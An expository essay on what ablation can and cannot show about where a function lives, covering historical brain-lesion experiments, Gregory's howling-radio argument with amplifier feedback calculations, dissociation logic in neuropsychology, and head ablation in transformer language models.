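# What ablation can and cannot show about where a function is located in a brain or neural network

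## What ablation is and how it is used to locate a function

Ablation is the deliberate removal or disabling of one component of a system to measure what changes. Physiologists developed it to study the brain, where a lesion is any damage to a part, whether caused by a surgeon, a stroke or a bullet. Researchers now also ablate components of artificial neural networks by overwriting the numbers those components produce. In both fields, the usual aim is to support a claim of localization, which is the claim that an identifiable part of the system performs a given function. The argument is that if an ability disappears when a part is removed, that part was responsible for the ability. Physiologists began disputing this inference almost as soon as the first careful experiments appeared.

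### Flourens and the pigeon's cerebellum

Pierre Flourens, a young French physiologist, did those experiments in the early 1820s, cutting away the brains of live pigeons a piece at a time. Earlier experimenters, such as Albrecht von Haller, had pressed on the brain or punctured it rather than removing parts, and could not tell how deep the instrument had gone or which inner part the pressure had affected. The naturalist Georges Cuvier reported on Flourens's results to the Académie des Sciences in Paris, and an English medical journal carried his report in its *Book Reviews* of June 1823.

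The best-known operation was on the cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the brain. Removing the first layers left the bird slightly weak and its movements a little out of harmony. At the middle layers its movements became quick and irregular, and it lost the power to fly, then to walk, then to stand. A shorter notice, printed under the heading *Medical and Physical Intelligence*, describes a stage in between, when the pigeon could no longer stand on its feet and propped itself up on its wings and tail. Its senses and its will seemed untouched: it saw a threatened blow coming and struggled to get out of the way. When Flourens removed the cerebral lobes and spared the cerebellum, he got roughly the reverse, a bird that did nothing of its own accord but kept its balance, and flew if someone threw it into the air. (Neuropsychologists would later call such a pair of opposite patterns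 a double dissociation.)

Flourens concluded in 1824 that the property of ordering or coordinating movements resides in the cerebellum (translated in Coco and Perciavalle, 2015, *Where did the motor function of the cerebellum come from?*). In his report, Cuvier called the organ "in some manner the regulator of locomotion", but in the closing summary he made only the different, more guarded claim that an intact cerebellum is "necessary to the regularity of locomotion".

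### The argument and what it assumes

Written out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The experimenter removed part P.
2. The system then lost ability F.
3. So P performs F.

Luigi Rolando, an Italian physiologist, had already used nearly the same premises to support a different theory. The cerebellum's thin leaves are stacked like the discs in Volta's new battery, so Rolando supposed that it generated the electricity that drives the muscles. Removing it should then paralyse the animal. According to Coco and Perciavalle, he removed the cerebellum of a young goat, which could no longer stand and died within a day, and he took this as confirmation of his theory. Flourens's animals could still move, though badly, which was evidence against the cerebellum being a power source. Both men performed the same operation, and closer observation of what the animals could still do distinguished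 the two theories.

Inferring the conclusion from the premises requires at least four assumptions: that damage only takes something away, that the remaining parts work as before, that no other part can do the same job, and that the test measures only F.

In *Researches on the Physiology of the Cerebellum* (1869), the American physician S. Weir Mitchell, who had ablated the cerebellum eighty-seven times, mostly in birds, argued that the symptoms that follow an ablation don't all come from losing the organ. He pointed out that cutting tissue irritates it, and that the irritation produces symptoms in distant organs. Mitchell thought this irritation caused much of the staggering in Flourens's pigeons, and that Flourens had mistaken it for an effect of the loss. Removing an organ can also add symptoms by releasing activity that the organ had suppressed, as when spinal reflexes grow stronger once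 the brain's influence is cut off.

In the 1980s, Alfonso Caramazza called the assumption about the remaining parts transparency. It holds that a patient's cognitive system is normal except for a local change. He paired it with fractionation, the assumption that damage can impair single components selectively. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, grant that selectivity is a matter of degree but reject transparency, because most connections between cortical areas run in both directions and damage to one area therefore disturbs the input to others. Their example is a patient, RV, with a lesion in the left frontal lobe. A scan also showed abnormally low metabolism much further back, in an area that deals with shape. RV took longer over complex shapes than over simple ones when the shapes were filled-in cells of a grid, and the effect vanished when the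 grid lines were removed. Scattering random clutter over the shapes did not bring the effect back, which counts against the explanation that the extra lines overloaded a damaged shape system. Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest that shape processing had merely become slow, so that an intact system for locations, which is normally slower, now supplied the answer cell by cell. On that reading, part of the symptom came from healthy tissue. They admit that other accounts are possible, and Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviewed transparency, fractionation and two more of Caramazza's assumptions and found all four still defensible.

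Mitchell's pigeons are relevant to the assumption that no other part can do the work of the part removed. He kept nine alive after removing large parts of the cerebellum. One of them, operated on in September 1868, at first threw itself into violent backward somersaults and could make no useful movement. It ate and drank by the eighteenth day and flew by the thirtieth, and in January Mitchell could tell it from other pigeons only because it tired sooner. He reasoned that if nothing is missing once the irritation has passed, then either the organ had no function or another organ has taken over its work and must have shared in it all along. That last conclusion doesn't follow, because another part might learn the work only after the injury. The evidence is also limited because Mitchell had usually scooped out about half the cerebellum, and in several birds he inferred from the yellowed, degenerated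 remnant that the rest had stopped working too.

A crude test can mislead an experimenter about which function an ablation has removed. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, held that the cerebellum houses the sexual drive. Coco and Perciavalle mention that the animals Flourens operated on failed when they tried to mate, because they could not keep their balance. An experimenter who counted only matings would have taken this as support for Gall. A crude test can also miss a loss. Kosslyn and Intriligator note that a patient who takes ten times as long as normal to answer will seem healthy if the examiner counts only errors.

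Gall himself raised the general objection when defending his theory. He asked how anyone could remove one part without affecting its neighbours, and denied that the loss of a function shows the missing part was solely responsible for it (Eling and Finger, 2019, *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*). He was right about that inference, though he was wrong about what the cerebellum does. In 1891 Luigi Luciani described weakness, slack muscles and unsteadiness in a dog that had survived the operation, which supported Flourens, and physiologists came to agree that the cerebellum refines movement. That account was incomplete, because since the 1990s neurologists have also found trouble with planning, spatial thinking and language in patients whose damage is confined to the cerebellum.

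### Making a difference, being necessary, performing

"P performs F" is the strongest of three claims that people often confuse. P makes a difference to F if removing P changes F. P is necessary for F if F cannot happen at all without P. P performs F if P's own operation carries out F.

Performing a function, being necessary for it, and affecting it when removed are three different properties, as the lighting in a kitchen at night shows. The ceiling lamp lights the room, and a second lamp on the same circuit switches on if the first goes out. If someone unscrews the ceiling lamp's bulb, the kitchen stays about as bright as before, so the bulb was lighting the room but was not necessary for it. Removing the fuse makes the room go dark, so the fuse is necessary for the lighting even though it gives no light. Painting the white walls dark grey makes the room dimmer, although white paint neither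 produces light nor is needed for it.

Comparing before and after establishes only that P made a difference under the conditions of the test. Lesion researchers often also claim, with some reason, that P was necessary. Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, imagines a gambler in a brain scanner. An area that is active during a risky bet may help to make the decision, or it may only drive the pounding heart that accompanies it, and imaging alone cannot distinguish the two. Studying patients with damage to that area can show whether people still decide normally without it. But an area may be necessary only for a limited time after the damage. Mitchell's pigeon could not fly in the first week after losing large parts of its cerebellum, but it could by the fifth.

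Showing that P performs F also requires an account of what P does, and the wording of F matters. The philosopher Rathkopf argues that no brain area has a behavioural task as its principal function. There is no tennis-forehand area, for example, even though some injury might badly spoil a forehand. If he is right, the conclusion that P performs F is false whenever F is a behavioural task, even if the experiment was flawless.

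The choice of P matters as much. Flourens shaved the cerebral cortex in slices, found that the senses and the will faded together, and concluded that these functions were spread evenly through it. W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* gives Gall's reply, that each slice had cut into all the organs at once. Gall was at least partly right, because from the 1860s others found localized functions in the cortex that Flourens had missed.

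### Ablation in a language model

People who study large language models now use the same argument. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can follow. It distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it, such as ablation.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every component reads from and adds to. The components sit in layers. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on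 each position separately and consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector back in proportion to it. Since components only add, the vector at the end is a sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The model computes its logits, one score per token in its vocabulary, from the final vector at the last position. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the correct token's score minus a competitor's. For the prompt "The capital of France is", this might be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

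To ablate a head, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the head's output with, for example, zeros or the head's average output, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The researcher then measures the effect as the drop in the logit difference. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron, a whole layer or a circuit, which is a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour.

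A brain lesion is less precise than an ablation in a network. Researchers cannot choose where a stroke occurs, and Fellows points out that patients may have differed from other people before the injury. If patients with frontal damage are impulsive, the reason may be that impulsive people have more accidents. Animal experimenters choose the site but still cause bleeding and swelling. Mitchell tried to make a reversible ablation by freezing the cerebellum with a chemical spray, but found that he could not confine the cold and that the blood rushing back produced most of the symptoms. In a network, the overwrite changes only the chosen numbers. The stored weights stay the same, so the next run starts from an intact model. Researchers can therefore repeat exactly the same ablation, which Gall complained no surgeon could do, on the same prompt or on ten thousand others, and use the undamaged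 model as the control.

Ablating a component this precisely does not guarantee that the other parts go on working as before, but in a transformer researchers can measure how much they change. A head's direct effect is the part of its influence on the output that does not pass through later components. To find it, researchers change only that head's term in the sum and freeze every other term at its original value. The total effect also includes how later components respond to the altered stream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and that removing the head's own term lowers it to 3, a direct effect of 2. When the later components run again on the altered stream, the difference might fall further, to 1, because some of them depended on the head's output. It might instead rise to 4.5 because some of them compensated for most of the loss without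 retraining, which researchers call self-repair. The total effect would then be only 0.5, although the head's direct effect was 2.

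## Why a symptom does not reveal what the missing part did

After an ablation, the remaining parts sometimes do something the intact system never did. An experimenter may conclude that the missing part had been preventing this behaviour. Richard Gregory, a British psychologist who studied visual perception, objected to this conclusion with an example about a broken radio.

### Gregory's radio

Gregory first published the argument in "Models and the localisation of function in the central nervous system", a paper for a 1958 symposium at the National Physical Laboratory. He returned to it in "The brain as an engineering problem" (1961), using the example of resistors, which limit the flow of current. Removing any one of several resistors in different places may make a radio howl, he wrote, but the link between resistor and howl may be very indirect, and nobody should say that the resistor's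 function is to inhibit howling. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, he describes someone taking "part" of a radio out and making it howl, which doesn't mean that the part was "a suppressor for howling".

Removing any one of several widely spaced resistors can make a radio howl. If a part's function were to prevent whatever symptom its removal causes, each of those resistors would be a howl suppressor, even though resistors have nothing to do with sound.

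In 1961 Gregory complained that neurophysiologists in a comparable position had postulated "suppressor regions" in the brain. Marion Hines, for example, had reported in 1937 that monkeys' limbs became stiff after she removed a narrow strip of cortex at the front edge of the motor area, which suggested that the strip normally reduced muscle tension. Other physiologists found that stimulating a strip in the same area weakened movements. This was better evidence because the brain was intact. But in 1950 Sloan and Jasper argued that this suppression was spreading depression, a loss of electrical activity that spreads slowly across the cortex after many kinds of irritation.

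The reason for the objection, given in the 2006 interview, is that removing a part leaves "a modified total system", in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed. The experimenter compares the intact radio with the damaged one and attributes the difference to the missing part. This is correct only if the rest of the radio does the same thing in both cases, which is Caramazza's transparency assumption applied to electronics. The assumption is false for the howling radio, because the valves (vacuum tubes that amplify the signal), the wiring and the loudspeaker together produce the howl after the resistor has been removed.

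Others had doubted the inference before Gregory, on different grounds. *One hundred years of neuropsychology* (2025) describes how the neurologist Kurt Goldstein attacked the nineteenth-century practice of treating damaged areas as the "seats" of lost functions. Goldstein also rejected the picture of the brain as a set of linked mechanisms, but Gregory accepted it and insisted that the brain is a gadget. Gregory's objection is harder to dismiss for someone who shares that picture, because it follows from how ordinary mechanisms behave.

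### An amplifier that howls

Feedback is one way a missing resistor can make a radio howl. Popular Electronics' *Feedback* (1956), a lesson for hobbyists, defines it as returning some of a device's output to its input. Positive feedback reinforces the input and raises the amplification. Enough of it makes the circuit oscillate at one frequency, leaving it useless as an amplifier. Negative feedback opposes the input and lowers the amplification.

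Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by 1000. A resistor returns a tenth of the output to the input with its sign reversed, which is negative feedback. A little of the output also leaks back by accident, perhaps between two wires that run too close together. This stray coupling returns 0.005 of the output with its sign unchanged, which is positive feedback. Then:

output = 1000 × (input − 0.1 × output + 0.005 × output)

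Moving the output terms to one side gives:

output × (1 + 100 − 5) = 1000 × input

gain = output / input = 1000 / 96 ≈ 10.4

The complete circuit amplifies about ten times, and the resistor sets that figure. If the valves age and the amplifier's own gain drops from 1000 to 500, the circuit's gain falls only from 10.4 to 10.3. Engineers give up most of the amplifier's own gain to get this stability.

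Now someone removes the resistor. Only the stray coupling still returns anything to the input, and a signal that goes once around the loop comes back 1000 × 0.005 = 5 times as large. This factor is the loop gain. A faint click of one millivolt returns as 5 millivolts, then 25, then 125, until the amplifier can deliver no more. In a real set the leaked signal arrives in step with the input only at certain frequencies, so the growing signal settles into a tone, and the listener hears a howl. (Putting the numbers into the gain formula gives 1000 / (1 − 5) = −250, but the circuit never settles at that value, because any disturbance grows.)

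The same resistor does the same job in sets with less stray coupling, yet its removal has different results there:

| Stray coupling | Gain with the resistor | After removing the resistor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.9 | gain of 1000, no howl |
| 0.0005 | 9.95 | gain of 2000, no howl |
| 0.005 | 10.4 | howl |

An experimenter with the first set might call the resistor a volume limiter, which is close to the truth, while one with the third might call it a howl suppressor. Their descriptions differ because of a leak elsewhere in the radio, which raises the gain only from 9.9 to 10.4 while the resistor is in place.

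### One howl, many causes

Old repair manuals confirm that a symptom reveals little about the part. RCA's *Service Data Chart* for its Radiola receivers lists several unrelated causes of an audio howl, including reversed loudspeaker leads, vibrating elements inside the valves and an open bypass capacitor. A bypass capacitor gives stray signals a short route to ground, and an open one has a broken connection, so it has the same effect as a missing one. In the example above, suppose that losing such a capacitor raises the stray coupling from 0.005 to 0.12. The positive feedback then contributes a loop gain of 120 against the resistor's 100, and the set howls even though the resistor is still in place.

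Removing a part can cause a symptom even if the signal never passed through that part. Radio TV Training School's *Lesson 49*, from a repair course of the late 1940s, tells the repairer of an oscillating set to begin by measuring the supply voltages on certain valves. If they are too high, the cause is very often an open or defective bleeder resistor. This resistor draws a steady current from the power supply, which helps keep the voltage down. Without it the voltage rises, which can make the valves amplify more, and a stray loop gain of 0.8 may then rise past 1, enough for the set to oscillate. Radio repairers regularly met this indirect connection between part and symptom, which supports Gregory's argument.

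The repairers were still good at tracing a howl to a faulty part. They had a circuit diagram and were looking for the part that had failed, which is easier than working out what an unknown part does.

Some parts do suppress howling. Louis Hazeltine's neutrodyne receivers of the 1920s contained small capacitors whose only purpose was to cancel the stray coupling inside the valves. Removing one could make the set oscillate, just as removing the gain-setting resistor does in the example. An experimenter who has only the howl to go on therefore cannot tell whether the missing part suppressed howling, as the capacitor did, or did something else, as the resistor did.

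Spinal reflexes grow stronger when surgeons cut the spinal cord off from the brain, but the increase alone does not show that the brain normally inhibits them. Other evidence makes inhibition a good explanation. In 1946, for instance, Magoun and Rhines stimulated a region low in the brainstem of cats and saw reflexes weaken or disappear. The region was present and active in that experiment, so the result did not depend on how the spinal cord behaves without it.

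Most lesion studies record lost abilities rather than new behaviours such as a howl, but the same damage can appear as either, depending on the test. A howling radio drowns out the news. If the test is whether a listener can follow the news, the radio has lost an ability, and the experimenter may conclude that the resistor reproduced speech. That conclusion is no better than concluding that the resistor suppressed howling. Similarly, a patient who stops speaking may have lost something that produces speech, or may have a speech system that still works but receives abnormal input from elsewhere.

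### Telephone lines and coupled circuits

Gregory thought ablation worked well on systems made of independent parts running side by side, such as telephone lines. If an engineer cuts one line, one subscriber loses service and everybody else's calls go on as before. The engineer can tell from the loss whom the line served, because cutting a line removes only what that line contributed.

In a tightly coupled system, the output can't be divided into pieces that each belong to one part. The amplifier's gain of 10.4 can't be split between the resistor and the valves, because their two figures enter the formula as a ratio. Removing the resistor therefore doesn't take away a share of the gain, and in two of the three sets in the table it raises the gain a hundredfold or more.

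Some parts of the brain carry signals, much as telephone lines do. Gregory allowed in 1961 that ablation could give direct information about pathways and about projection areas, the regions of cortex where signals from the senses arrive. The best example is the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Neighbouring points in it receive signals from neighbouring points in the visual field, so the position of a small wound there determines the position of the blind patch it leaves. During the First World War, the neurologist Gordon Holmes used soldiers' head wounds to map which parts of this cortex serve which parts of the visual field. Later work refined his map, but its layout was broadly right.

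A blind patch caused by damage to the visual cortex shows which part of the scene the damaged tissue dealt with, but not what the tissue did with the signals. In 1959 and later, Hubel and Wiesel discovered by recording from single cells that many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles.

According to *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (2010), when one brain region is damaged, seemingly intact regions lose some of the excitation or inhibition they used to receive, may become underactive or overactive, and may then reorganise. The paper concludes that locating the lesion is not the same as locating the lost function. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson made nearly the same point about speech in 1874.

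A symptom can come partly from how the surviving parts of the brain affect each other, as James Sprague showed in cats in 1966. After he removed much of the visual cortex on one side, a cat ignored objects in the opposite half of its visual field. The usual inference would be that the missing cortex was responsible for turning towards those objects. Sprague then damaged the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, one of a pair of midbrain structures that help to direct the eyes and head. The cat turned towards objects on the neglected side again, although its cortex was still missing. The usual explanation is that the first operation had upset a balance between the two sides, which left one colliculus under too much inhibition, and that the second operation relieved it. The first operation alone could not have revealed this interaction. The missing cortex had certainly done something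 too, because the cats did not recover normal vision.

A transformer combines Gregory's two kinds of system. A head's direct effect comes from its own term in the final sum, much as each subscriber has a line. Its total effect also includes the response of later layers, as in a coupled system. Signals run only forwards through the layers while the model computes a token, so removing a head cannot start a loop like the amplifier's. Still, some heads normally lower the correct token's score, and researchers may be tempted to call them suppressors.

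### What is it that the experimenter localizes?

Gregory also argued that without a functional model, meaning an account of how the system works, nobody can say what function an ablation has localized. "Sets the gain" describes the resistor well, but it makes sense only to someone who knows that the circuit contains an amplifier and a feedback path. Someone who knows the radio only from outside can describe only its outputs, such as music, speech, hiss or howling, and none of those words describes what the resistor does.

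Speech and memory are also names for outputs, the things a person does. The parts of the brain that make them possible may do things that everyday language has no word for. The same problem arises in Jonas and Kording's experiment, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, where the outputs are video games. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had applied a similar radio comparison to cell research in 2002.

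This complaint is separate from the one about the howl. Even if removing a part left every other part working as before, an experimenter who knew only the names of the outputs could still describe the missing part wrongly. With a correct model, the rest of the system would still change, but the experimenter could predict the change. The amplifier calculation, for example, predicts a howl in the third set and none in the first two.

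In the interview, Gregory grants that it is "very, very broadly" correct to say that vision is in one part of the brain and memory in another, but he objects to deducing from ablation what each part does. He extends the objection to brain scans, because an area that becomes more active is also part of an interacting whole.

### What the defenders can keep

Many lesion inferences remain valid despite the radio example. It is true that removing the resistor made the set howl, and that the resistor was necessary for quiet operation in that set. Both facts can be useful to somebody who doesn't know how a radio works.

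Surgeons can use a symptom to decide which parts of the brain to spare without knowing what those parts do. Before removing a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures, a surgeon may briefly disrupt a spot on the cortex with electrical stimulation. If the patient stops speaking, the surgeon tries to leave that spot in place. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) describes the limits of this reasoning. Sparing one spot does not guarantee that speech survives, because the surgeon may still remove another that speech needs. A speech problem in a new patient also does not show that the same area is damaged, because when many areas support an ability, its loss shows only that something among them has gone wrong.

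*Methods matter* (2018) defends lesion studies by arguing, much as Fellows does, that only interfering with a region can confirm its causal role. Gregory's argument does not count against this claim. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (2018) makes a stronger claim, that if damage to a region impairs a function, we can infer that the region had a crucial role in that function in the intact brain. Its example is H.M., a patient who could form almost no lasting new memories of events after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus and some nearby tissue on both sides.

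Whether the inference holds depends on what "crucial role" means. If it means that people with normal brains need the region to form such memories, H.M. is good evidence, although the paper warns that problems from before the damage can confuse the result, and he had severe epilepsy. If it means that the region itself forms the memories, the inference is open to Gregory's objection. H.M.'s intelligence and conversation remained largely normal, so a general disturbance, like a howl that drowns out everything, is unlikely. This does not rule out a disturbance confined to the systems that handle memory.

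The best reply for defenders of ablation is that they can start with a hypothesis about the parts, predict what losing each one would do, and test the prediction, rather than infer a function from a symptom. Suppose someone suspects that a calculator adds binary digits with a half-adder. This circuit has one gate for the sum digit, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and another for the carry digit, which outputs 1 when both are. Disabling the carry gate, so that it always outputs 0, should change the answer to 1 + 1 from 10 (binary for two) to 00 and leave the other sums right. Disabling the sum gate in the same way should make the answers to 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 wrong but leave 1 + 1 right.

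A rival hypothesis is that the calculator looks up each of the four possible answers in a table. Losing one stored answer could explain the error on 1 + 1, but not why one ablation spoils both 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, so that second result favours the half-adder. The table hypothesis could still be true if the ablation damaged two entries at once, but its defenders would have to explain why it damaged those two.

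The same approach settles the dispute about the resistor. Both hypotheses predict a howl in the third radio, so the howl can't show which is right. An experimenter who suspects stray coupling can add shielding until almost no coupling remains, then remove the resistor again. If the resistor only suppresses howling, removing it should change nothing, because there is no howl left to suppress. If it sets the gain, the gain should jump from about 10 to about 1000.

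## What single and double dissociations can establish

Disabling the half-adder's carry gate spoils one sum and spares the others, and disabling its sum gate does the reverse. Neuropsychologists cannot disable chosen parts of a patient's brain, so they look for the same contrast among people with different brain injuries from strokes and accidents. A single dissociation is damage that impairs one task and leaves another intact, or much less impaired. A double dissociation is a pair of cases with opposite patterns, one worse at task 1 and the other at task 2.

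### One task may simply be harder

Moderate damage to a system can spoil one task and spare another that uses the same system, because the first task draws on it more heavily. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this a resource artefact, where "resource" means whatever the damage reduces, such as the number of working cells. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives the example that many people can walk but not run. Nobody infers from this that walking and running use different legs and lungs, because running plainly demands more of the same ones.

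By 1930, Karl Lashley had found that destroying more than 15 per cent of a rat's cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while losses of up to 50 per cent left the habit of running a simpler maze unaffected. A rat that had lost 30 per cent would therefore show a single dissociation between the two mazes, even though no part of its cortex was reserved for complex mazes.

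The artefact works in only one direction. Poor lungs can leave someone able to walk but not run, but they can't leave someone able to run but not walk. A single dissociation is therefore much stronger evidence when the supposedly more demanding task survives. Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes such a case. In the 1960s, the dominant model of memory held that new material reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M. fitted this model well, since he could repeat six digits but kept almost no new memories. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about K.F., a man with a head injury who could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material at a normal rate. Shallice replied that this was theoretically impossible, and on the accepted model it was, because long-term learning needed everything that short-term memory needed and more. The model lost support to rivals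 that included a second route into long-term memory.

### Teuber's second patient

Researchers usually have no such model for working out which task needs more. Hans-Lukas Teuber faced this problem in 1955 when he considered lesions of both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, which impair the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if the same lesions spared the ability to tell things apart by touch, he pointed out, vision might merely be the more vulnerable of two abilities that both depend on the temporal lobes. He therefore asked for a lesion elsewhere that impairs touch and spares vision. He named the combined pattern double dissociation and wrote that "conclusive proof" required it. Lawrence Weiskrantz later objected that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty, though he didn't think this made the argument less valuable.

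A well-documented pair of patients appears in Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*. J.J., a retired executive, had had a stroke. P.S., who ran a small contracting business, had taken a severe blow to the head. Six months after their injuries both men tried to name the same 144 pictures:

| | Animals (46 pictures) | Everything else (98 pictures) |
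|---|---|---|
| J.J. | 91% | 20% |
| P.S. | 39% | 82% |

(P.S. was also bad at vegetables, of which he named 25 per cent. Without them his score on the non-animals was 89.5 per cent.)

Most of J.J.'s errors, and many of P.S.'s, were words related in meaning to the correct one. J.J. called a bench a chair, and P.S. called a kangaroo a giraffe. Both men also had trouble understanding words. Asked to define "heron", J.J. described a tall bird with a long neck that stands in water, and P.S. said it was a fish. Asked about apricots, P.S. compared them to small peaches, while J.J. knew only that they were some kind of fruit. Poor vision can't explain such errors, since both men made them with spoken words and no picture in view.

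Other researchers had suggested that patients have trouble identifying animals more often because animals look alike and are hard to tell apart. This resource artefact might account for P.S., but not for J.J., who did best on pictures of animals. Familiarity doesn't explain the difference between the two patients either, because P.S. hunted and watched wildlife documentaries, while J.J. had no particular interest in animals and preferred carpentry.

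### What a crossover rules out

Suppose that both tasks depend on a single resource r, and that having more of it never lowers a patient's score on either task. A patient's scores are then g₁(r) on task 1 and g₂(r) on task 2. Patients A and B have amounts r_A and r_B.

1. A beats B on task 1, so g₁(r_A) > g₁(r_B).
2. If A had the same amount of the resource as B, or less, A's score could not be higher. So r_A > r_B.
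3. Since g₂ never falls as r rises, g₂(r_A) ≥ g₂(r_B).

On the single-resource account, B therefore cannot beat A on task 2. If B does, the account is false, no matter how hard either task is or how suddenly performance on it collapses. J.J. beat P.S. by 52 percentage points on animals, so on this account he had more of the resource. But P.S. beat him by 61 points on everything else.

The proof compares two patients on the same task. Comparing each patient's own two scores is not enough, as Shallice showed. Imagine that task 1 withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

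| | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 60% | 95 | 60 |
| Patient B | 20% | 5 | 20 |

A single resource can explain the scores of two lesioned systems, A and B, when A does better on task 1 than on task 2, B does better on task 2 than on task 1, and A beats B on both tasks. Many people would still call this pattern a double dissociation.

Some definitions also require each patient to be normal on one of the tasks. Davies explains that the crossover could still be due to chance. Suppose 80 is the lowest normal score, A scores 95 on task 1 and 79 on task 2, and B scores 40 and 81. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, but B's two-point lead on task 2 could be luck. The crossover has to be large enough to rule out chance. J.J. and P.S. meet that condition. They also named the whole set of pictures in seven sessions over two weeks, and in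 every session J.J. led on animals by at least 20 points and P.S. led by far more on the rest.

### Two tasks that share both parts

Refuting the single-resource account does not show that each task has a part of its own. Let a system have two parts, whose condition ranges from 0 (destroyed) to 1 (healthy). Call these values x and y, and let performance on the two tasks be:

P₁ = 0.6x + 0.4y

P₂ = 0.4x + 0.6y

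| | x | y | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patient A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Patient B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

B scores higher than A on task 1 and lower on task 2. Because the scores cross over, a single resource could not have produced them. But both tasks use both parts, so it would be wrong to conclude that one part performs task 1 and the other performs task 2.

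According to the philosopher of science Clark Glymour, in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1994), a double dissociation can arise even if both tasks use exactly the same modules (parts that each do a distinct job). To put invented numbers on his example of naming shapes, suppose that naming a rectangle takes 30 per cent of the first module's capacity and 70 per cent of the second's, and that naming an oval takes 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. An injury that halves the first module's capacity leaves the patient able to name rectangles perfectly but unable to name ovals. Halving the second module's capacity does the opposite. Each patient is therefore normal on one task, unlike the patients in the previous example.

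Destroying either module completely would abolish both abilities and so show that both depend on it. Similarly, setting x to 0 in the earlier example lowers both scores, to 0.4 and 0.6. But neuropsychologists rarely know how much of a module has survived, because the module is usually a hypothesis.

Shallice had argued that a double dissociation shows that at least one of the tasks uses a module that the other does not. Glymour's example refutes this. A double dissociation still supports the weaker conclusion that the system has at least two parts and the tasks do not rely on them equally.

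The weaker conclusion matters for J.J. and P.S. because their scores do not show that the brain has a store reserved for animals. Hillis and Caramazza found that J.J. was also fairly good at vehicles and that P.S. was worse at vehicles than at most of the other things he could name. They suggest the damage may have spared or impaired some feature that animals and vehicles share, perhaps the ability to move. If so, knowledge about movement might contribute a lot to recognising a dog and a little to recognising a bench, as x contributes unequally to the two tasks above. Hillis and Caramazza leave open whether the brain stores each meaning whole, next to others of its category, or builds it from such features. They still conclude that the brain organises word meanings by category, which is a stronger claim than the crossover alone supports.

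### When one process helps one task and hurts the other

The proof that a double dissociation requires more than one process fails if increasing a single process's output improves one task and worsens the other. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) argues that a single process can therefore produce both single and double dissociations.

Two patients can show opposite patterns of scores on a memory test even if their memories are equally good. Suppose they look at faces, some of which they have seen before, and say whether each is familiar. One score counts the old faces they recognise and the other counts the new faces they correctly reject. A patient who says yes to almost everything will do well on the old faces and badly on the new ones, and a cautious patient will do the reverse, even if they differ only in how readily they say yes.

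Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, which they called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which the two scores change in the same direction and another in which they change in opposite directions. Suppose the patients score as follows:

| | Old faces recognised | New faces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Eager patient | 90% | 40% |
| Cautious patient | 50% | 85% |
| Third patient | 40% | 30% |

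Readiness to say yes can explain the first two rows but not the third. The third patient recognises fewer old faces than the eager patient, which would mean being less ready to say yes, but also rejects fewer new faces, which would mean being more ready. Something else must differ, presumably memory.

The same reasoning works for any single process, as long as each score only rises or only falls as the process gets stronger. Plotting one score against the other then gives a line that always rises or always falls, so the process can't produce a reversed association, which requires a line that does both.

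J.J.'s later test supplies a comparison missing from the six-month results for him and P.S. Thirteen months after his stroke, J.J. named every animal and between 58 and 70 per cent of the pictures in every other category except vehicles, where he scored higher. His scores for animals and furniture had both risen since the six-month test, when he did better than P.S. on one and worse on the other. Together these results form a reversed association, so the case against a single process does not depend on assuming that such a process must help with both animals and furniture.

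How much more a reversed association shows is in dispute. Dunn and Kirsner held that it can occur only if the underlying processes vary independently of each other. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, gave a counterexample. Let a process have strength p, and let a second process have strength −p², so that the first completely determines the second. Task 1 depends on the sum of the two, p − p². Let task 2 depend on p alone:

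| p | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Both scores rise from the first row to the second. From the second to the third, task 1 falls while task 2 keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though a single number determines both scores. Kadlec and van Rooij also showed that a crossover is enough on its own to refute a single process if every function involved is increasing, as the proof above assumes.

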